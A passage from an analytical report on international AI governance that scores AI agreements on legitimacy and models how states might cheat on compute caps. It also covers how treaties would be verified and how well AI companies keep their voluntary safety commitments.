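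Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also warned that limiting perplexity would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. This can make a model much better at writing software or carrying out long plans without making it better at predicting ordinary text, so two models could have the same perplexity even though one was far more capable and potentially far more dangerous.

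A company might easily game the measure by altering its model to spread its probabilities more evenly while keeping the words in the same order of likelihood. If the probability of every word in the passage fell from 1/2 to 1/4, for example, the perplexity would double from 2 to 4, but the model's best guesses would stay the same. Inspectors who knew about this trick could test for it, but they would then need rules about how companies may adjust their models, which would make the measure more complicated.

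Anthropic has a stake in the limit because it competes with OpenAI and would have to obey it too. But its objections are easy to check, because any company can compare a model's perplexity before and after reinforcement learning with its performance on real tasks.

Whaling regulators made a similar mistake. The whaling commission set its Antarctic quotas in "blue whale units", in which one blue whale equalled two fin whales, two and a half humpbacks or six sei whales. The arithmetic was clear, but the units roughly measured how much oil a whale would yield, not how many whales of each species were left. A fleet could therefore stay within the quota while wiping out the rarest species.

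### Scoring the rules

The table scores the US–China incident channel, the Council of Europe convention and the perplexity limit on Franck's four properties, on the same 0 to 2 scale as the two continental shelf texts. The last column assumes companies have already agreed on a number and a test passage.

| Property | Incident channel | Council of Europe convention | Perplexity limit |
|---|---|---|---|
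| Determinacy | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Symbolic validation | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Coherence | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Adherence | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 3 | 5 | 2 |

The channel scores no points for determinacy because the public texts don't specify what a government has to report. It scores one point for symbolic validation because two presidents announced it during a state visit and it resembles the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963. It treats the two countries alike but leaves out others that an incident might affect. Both states consented to it, though not by treaty.

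The convention defines AI systems and sets out duties, but many clauses let governments choose the "appropriate" measures. It is new, but it comes from the organisation behind the European Convention on Human Rights. It is weak on coherence because the same company, doing the same thing, may face direct duties in one member state and only indirect ones in another. It does best on adherence because states negotiated it as a treaty through accepted procedures.

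The perplexity limit is the clearest of the three rules, but it has no history and no state has adopted it. Kaplan's criticism is most damaging to the limit's coherence, which requires treating like cases alike. The limit could restrict a model that predicts text well while allowing an equally dangerous one trained by reinforcement learning. The 1958 continental shelf rule let countries claim more seabed as drilling equipment improved. A perplexity limit, though it uses a precise number instead of a vague phrase, would similarly let companies build more capable models as reinforcement learning improved.

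The scores are judgements, and as with the shelf texts, the ranking depends partly on how the properties are weighted. The convention scores at least as well as the channel on every property, so no weighting would put the channel ahead. The perplexity limit would rank above the channel if determinacy had more than one and a half times the weight of each other property, and above the convention if determinacy had more than four times the weight.

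A better capability limit would probably combine several tests and replace them as companies learned to game them. That would make the rule more coherent but less determinate, because no company could be sure which tests it would face next year. The choice of tests would also matter. If the companies made it, they would be setting their own limits, and if the United States and China did, Pakistan would have a stronger case that pacing had become gatekeeping.

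## Which compliance findings carry over to AI agreements

The US–China incident channel requires little of either government, but a limit on AI capabilities would require large sacrifices, so the same theory of compliance is unlikely to fit both. An agreement's depth, meaning how much it requires governments to give up, is the best guide to which findings apply.

### Shallow and deep agreements

Governments usually give up little by warning another country about an AI incident, or by adopting a shared standard for testing models if their companies already run similar tests. A state gains almost nothing by breaking such a promise, so noncompliance would most likely come from the unclear terms and overstretched officials that Chayes and Chayes describe. The incident channel's threshold for a warning, for example, is still unclear. The two governments could easily address these problems by defining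 a "serious incident", naming the staff responsible and running drills.

Governments neglect even simple duties. Finke (2026) points out in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that only 57 of the 194 parties to the Paris Agreement had reported new climate targets by September 2025, seven months after the deadline. Some of the late governments probably lacked the staff, and others may have wanted to avoid announcing a target that voters or industries would dislike.

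A duty to report incidents can also suddenly conflict with a government's interests. When a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in April 1986, the Soviet government did not announce it publicly until Swedish monitors detected the radiation two days later. A government that lost control of its own AI model would have similar reasons to stay silent, and foreign monitors might have nothing to detect.

A cap on training compute, the computing power used to make a model, would be much deeper. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes banning training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and monitoring those above 10²². DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, which anyone could download in 2025, took about four and five times the upper limit, respectively. The United States and China would therefore have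 to stop their companies from training new models even with as much compute as some publicly available models had already used. The proposal would also bar anyone from keeping more than 16 of 2025's top AI chips, together worth about $500,000, outside monitored facilities.

The proposal also restricts research, because better algorithms would otherwise make the cap ineffective. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, the cap would have to fall by a factor of 243 to hold capability steady for five years. The new cap would be about 4 × 10²¹ operations, which is below the level where monitoring starts. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) also argues that neither chip controls nor research limits would be enough alone. As the necessary computing falls, more actors can break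 the agreement. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, call the level at which a policy stops working its "enforcement breaking point".

The table gives a judgement of how well the main findings transfer to each kind of agreement.

| Finding | Incident reports and shared standards | Cap on training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear terms and weak administration cause violations. | Applies, with high confidence | Applies in part, since the leading powers have the staff but could dispute the terms |
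| Demanding rules need penalties. | Barely applies | Applies, with fairly high confidence |
| People cooperate more under a rule they chose together. | Probably applies | Low confidence, because the stakes are so much larger than in the experiments |
| Officials expect more compliance when all members take part in decisions. | Moderate confidence | Low confidence, because the survey did not say how demanding the rules were |
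| States stop applying penalties they think unfair. | Barely applies, since there are few penalties | Moderate confidence, for states that would have to help enforce the cap |

### Cheating in a race

In the enforcement model, punishment that imposes a loss of L in every future period deters a gain of at most L × d/(1 − d), where d is how much a state values the next period compared with this one.

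A country that breaks a tariff treaty stays exposed to retaliation for as long as it trades, but one that breaks a compute cap may get so far ahead that the others can no longer hurt it. Suppose a patient government has a discount factor d of 0.95, but in each period there is a 26 percent chance that its lead puts it beyond punishment. Its effective d is then 0.95 × 0.74, or about 0.70. At that value, endless punishment deters a gain of at most 2.33 times the loss per period, compared with 19 times when d is 0.95.

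If the gain is larger than that, only a sense of obligation can make up the difference. The next table shows the required size of m, the loss a state feels from breaking a rule it considers legitimate. The table assumes that L is 1 and that a cheater gains 1 per period until detected.

| Periods before detection | Total gain | m needed if d = 0.95 | m needed if d = 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
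| 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 2.67 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 7.67 |

If m is 0.2, legitimacy changes the decision in the race only when detection takes between 2.33 and 2.53 periods. If detection takes ten periods, breaking the rule would have to feel worse than seven periods of punishment. Some governments may feel that strongly about a rule, but designing a treaty on that assumption would be reckless.

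Early detection makes legitimacy useful again by reducing the gain that it has to offset. It may also raise d, because a cheater caught early has not yet got far enough ahead to escape punishment. (The table ignores the fact that late detection also postpones the punishment, which makes slow detection even worse.)

Fear of the race itself can help too. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, model two powers deciding whether to keep an agreement. Keeping it is worth 1 to each, winning a race is worth W, and losing the race or suffering a catastrophe is worth 0. If c is the chance that a race ends in catastrophe, and p is the first cheater's chance of winning if it doesn't, a state should comply when

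W × (1 − c) × p < 1.

If winning is worth 1.5 times as much as cooperating (W = 1.5) and c is 0.1, a party gains by cheating only if its chance of winning, p, is above 0.74. Quick detection would keep p close to 0.5, so both parties should comply. But if winning is worth twice as much as cooperating, a party gains by cheating once p exceeds 0.56.

If the chance of catastrophe is high enough, cheating is a mistake even for a state that is sure it would win. Aarne and Petrie put that threshold at 1/W, but their inequality implies 1 − 1/W. When W is 1.5, the chance of catastrophe has to exceed one in three, not two in three. Convincing evidence about the danger might improve compliance more than a fairer procedure would, so the UN's scientific panel could have a role even though it binds nobody. Their model probably exaggerates this effect, because it treats defeat by a rival as no better than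 catastrophe, and most governments would prefer defeat.

### How long could a pause last?

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) applies similar reasoning to a 36-month pause between a leader and a follower six months behind. Each country gets 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. A country that cheats gets 3.2 if it isn't caught in time and 1.0 if it is. Cheating stops being attractive once the chance of timely detection reaches about 32 percent, because 0.68 × 3.2 + 0.32 × 1.0 is roughly 2.5. Inspectors therefore don't need to catch every violation to deter cheating, although at that level a country that cheated anyway would still succeed about two times in three.

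In this model, legitimacy can reduce the monitoring an agreement needs, but it must have a much larger effect to replace monitoring. If legitimacy lowered each country's payoff from breaking the agreement by a further 0.2, the required chance of detection would fall from 32 to 23 percent. Without any monitoring, the reduction would have to be 0.7, nearly half of what each country gains from cooperating.

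The pause also gets harder to maintain. Both countries keep acquiring chips, so a secret programme that starts later makes faster progress. The follower would need 12 months to catch up if it cheated on the first day, but only 5.7 months if it waited two years. Inspectors then have less time to find the programme, which makes adequate monitoring more expensive. In Gan's main example, the cost exceeds what the countries are willing to pay after about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend that to about 32 months, and the extra loss of 0.2 would extend it to roughly 29. Legitimacy could therefore be quite valuable in an agreement that already has inspectors.

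Closer rivals have less time. A follower with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, and the agreement could never start at the original monitoring cost. Gan chose the payoffs for illustration, so the exact dates mean little. The direction of the result is more reliable because it depends mainly on compute continuing to grow during the pause.

### Reputation and verification

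Finke considers a compute limit among powers that cannot halt each other's AI development, and assumes they would comply mainly because a violation would damage their reputation. This is a weak incentive in a race. Reputation matters to a state that needs other countries' trade and trust, but Finke admits that states with advanced AI may gain little from trading with those without it. Concern for reputation also restrains a state only if it expects its violation to be detected.

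Finke therefore lets states withdraw lawfully. The limits would last five years while a new organisation determined when they could be safely relaxed, and in extraordinary circumstances a state could leave with four months' notice. Four months is also the shortest time in which anyone has built a frontier data centre. An exit clause should reduce the temptation to cheat secretly, and it may persuade cautious governments to join. But it can also improve the compliance record without making anyone safer, because a state that would have broken the treaty can now leave it legally, as the United States did with the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty.

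Scher and colleagues rely on stronger measures. Members would track chips, inspect data centres, impose sanctions and, as a last resort, disrupt a dangerous project. Scher and colleagues concede that governments don't yet have the will to do this, and suggest starting with transparency and building up to the full agreement.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check whether states are complying with such agreements. Three use hardware: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. States could probably get around these methods until engineers have done much more work on them. The other three are whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Governments could start using these with little preparation,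 but their success would depend on how many people knew about a violation and how well they kept the secret.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, also find that most verification methods need years of development, though inspectors could start counting chips in data centres immediately if governments let them in. The report recommends tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centres, because relatively few companies are involved in making chips.

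### Why monitoring may matter more for AI

In the survey of international officials, independent monitoring did not clearly raise the amount of compliance they expected. The result is weak evidence against spending so much effort on verification, because the survey did not specify the fictional organisation's rules and the officials could not tell whether a violation would be easy to hide. Compliance with many international duties is fairly easy to see. Anyone can check whether a parliament has passed a law or a government has submitted a report, so inspectors add little.

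Monitoring also needs consequences to deter violations. Certain detection without a penalty gives a state no more reason to comply than a severe penalty without any chance of detection. The survey does not establish whether monitoring and sanctions work better together.

A secret training run may be hard to detect, like the Soviet fleets' illegal whaling and unlike a missing report. The same chips can serve customers or train a new model, and an outsider may not be able to tell which they are doing. Self-reports would therefore be of little use against a determined cheater, and independent monitoring could matter much more than the survey suggests. Researchers could test this by repeating the survey and telling half the officials that violations are easy to hide.

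Inspections can expose trade and military secrets, a risk that tariff treaties mostly avoid. Each side may also suspect that the other has tampered with the equipment. Aarne and Petrie suggest that rival blocs could each build the tamper-proof cases for the other's chips, so that each has a reason to make them hard to open. This is a practical form of procedural fairness, since neither country has to trust an inspector who works for its rival.

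### Leading AI powers

For the United States and China, fairness mostly means reciprocity. Neither is likely to accept limits unless it can see that the other is bound by them too. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months.

The experiments on voting support this emphasis, since they suggest that people cooperate when they expect others to do the same. A vote could create that expectation in the laboratory, but rival powers would need inspections, because a state can easily make a public promise it does not intend to keep.

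Reciprocal rules can still produce unequal results. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would give up America's lead. Aarne and Petrie suggest that if the leader does not want an equal agreement, the country behind could offer it concessions. That might be a sensible bargain, but China could reasonably ask why it should make concessions for a rule that binds both sides equally. China's reaction would matter because, in Gan's model, the length of a pause depends on how much the follower gains from cooperating. If the leader expected to win 55 percent of the control at stake in a race instead of half, the follower would gain less, and the pause would last about 11 months instead of 19.

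A country that leads in AI may also have to promise not to abuse its position. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how the United States could reassure other countries that it would not use its AI to dominate them. Such promises would be easier to believe if other countries could check what American systems were built to do, but the technology for that is not ready.

### States that host chips and data centres

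A treaty run by Washington and Beijing would depend on other governments. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print their finest patterns. Inspectors would also need to visit data centres in many countries. A host government that thinks the agreement unfair can obstruct it without openly rejecting it, by delaying visas, keeping poor records or failing to investigate smuggling, as some African governments ignored the flight ban on Libya.

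Scher and colleagues expect American and Chinese influence to bring nearly every country into their proposed agreement. Their proposal would offer countries security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and would impose sanctions where these incentives failed. Sanctions might get a country to sign, but Hurd's account of coercion implies that the enforcers would then have to keep monitoring it closely. Monitoring would take less effort if the host country were willing.

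The evidence supports sharing benefits with the countries that host AI chips more strongly than it supports giving them more votes. Russia closed its CFC factories after donors paid for the closures, and elites' confidence in international institutions was more closely related to what their country gained from those institutions than to how much influence it had in them. No study has tested either approach on countries that host AI chips. A fair offer might combine guaranteed access to computing with a real part in deciding how inspections work, since host governments know more about their own ports and data centres than outsiders do.

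Existing agreements have not given all these countries a voice. Gomez et al. (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, note that no Southeast Asian state helped negotiate the Council of Europe's AI convention, although Malaysia has become an important location for data centres. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) argues more generally that developing countries bear heavy compliance burdens but have hardly any influence on decisions. It proposes, among other things, a hearing on compliance. A hearing like the one Russia got under the Montreal Protocol would help establish whether a host that fails to track its chips is unable or unwilling to do so.

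Votes can also give hosts a way to get benefits. In one system that Aarne and Petrie discuss, AI chips would need regular software updates, and an agreed group of states would have to approve each one. A state in that group could withhold approval until the others shared the benefits more fairly. It could also threaten to withhold approval to get whatever it wanted, so Aarne and Petrie consider letting some of the states extend the use of the old software while negotiations continue.

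### Companies

AI companies have made many voluntary promises, which provide the best available record of compliance. The companies wrote many of these promises themselves, so they had far more say in them than most states have in a treaty.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on promises they had made since 2023. They turned the promises into 30 yes-or-no questions and answered them using evidence the companies had made public by the end of 2024. The average score was 53 percent, with OpenAI highest at 83 and Apple lowest at 13. The companies did worst on protecting their models' weights from theft, where the average was 17 percent and 11 companies scored zero.

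These scores measure what companies disclosed, which may be less than what they did. A company has good reasons not to publish the details of its defences against theft. The scores also don't show whether the promises changed companies' behaviour, because a company may have tested its models before it promised to. The same selection problem makes treaty compliance hard to interpret.

The record is clearer on a simpler promise, which companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, to publish frameworks for managing severe risks. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of the twenty signatories had not done so. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve existing frameworks against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 percent,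 and the highest was Anthropic's, at 34 percent. A company that adopted every rival's best practice would have scored 54 percent, so the low scores do not just reflect an impossible standard. Many frameworks are hard to break because they use phrases such as "may consider" for important decisions like pausing development.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gives the newest grades, based on evidence up to 3 June 2026. Anthropic got a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The index reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally if their models approached certain danger levels.

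The institute campaigns for strong action against catastrophic AI risks, and several of its reviewers share its concerns. Mistral told Axios that the grading penalises companies that release their models' weights. Both are reasons to treat the grades cautiously, but anyone can check the weakened promises by comparing old and new versions of the companies' policies. Stelling and colleagues had also found promises that seemed to weaken without a clear explanation.

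The record shows that companies do not always keep the rules they write. This does not refute the voting experiments, because the players in those games chose a single rule that bound everyone, while each AI company can change its own policy. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that when one company lowers its standards, the others have a commercial reason to follow. Some of the weakened promises now depend explicitly on what competitors do. Companies might be more likely to keep a common rule if outside auditors could assure each of them that its rivals were complying. The White House Accord promises auditors, but it is too early to tell whether this works.

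Penalties could help, but they are still small. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time the developer violates its own framework. That is unlikely to deter a company that expects to earn far more by releasing a model early. Such fines also give companies a reason to promise less, or to make vaguer promises. A regulator could avoid this by setting minimum terms that every framework must contain.

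### Does wide participation weaken an agreement?

Some advocates of a strict agreement want few countries to control it. Scher and colleagues would start with a council of just the United States and China, because an agreement can adapt fastest when few parties have to approve changes. If algorithms improve as quickly as they have in the past, a cap that takes three years to renegotiate will be 27 times too high by the time it changes. Negotiations among many countries may also produce a weaker cap to begin with, since a government that cares mostly about growth can refuse anything stricter. Downs found that environmental agreements usually changed behaviour more when they started with fewer members and stronger enforcement.

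The best reply is about effectiveness as much as fairness. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) suggests that the strongest argument for involving more countries is that AI rules have to be global to work, partly because bad actors can move. Scher and colleagues agree that the rules must apply everywhere, but disagree with advocates of universal voice about who should be able to change them.

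Countries can have a say without each having a veto. Under the Montreal Protocol, which nearly every country has joined, members try to reach consensus on faster cuts to the chemicals it already covers. If they fail, a two-thirds vote can bind everyone, provided it includes majorities of both developing and industrialised countries. An AI agreement could use a similar vote for its main rules and let a small council adjust the technical limits. Excluding important countries altogether is also risky. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (2026) warns that if the summits relied heavily on a network of government AI institutes, countries outside the network, such as China, might stop taking part.

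Consultation alone might help too. In the 1990 experiment on work targets, students thought the procedure fairer when they could speak, even if the decision was already final. Governments would probably be less forgiving than students if their comments never changed a decision, so the council would have to publish its reasons and sometimes revise its decisions.

The case for a small group is therefore much stronger for decisions about blocking changes than for decisions about who gets a hearing, and it is strongest in an emergency. Spending two months consulting on the definition of "serious incident" would do little harm. But in Gan's model, two months is almost half the time a follower with equal compute would need to catch up, so an urgent change to the cap would have to take effect first and be reviewed afterwards.
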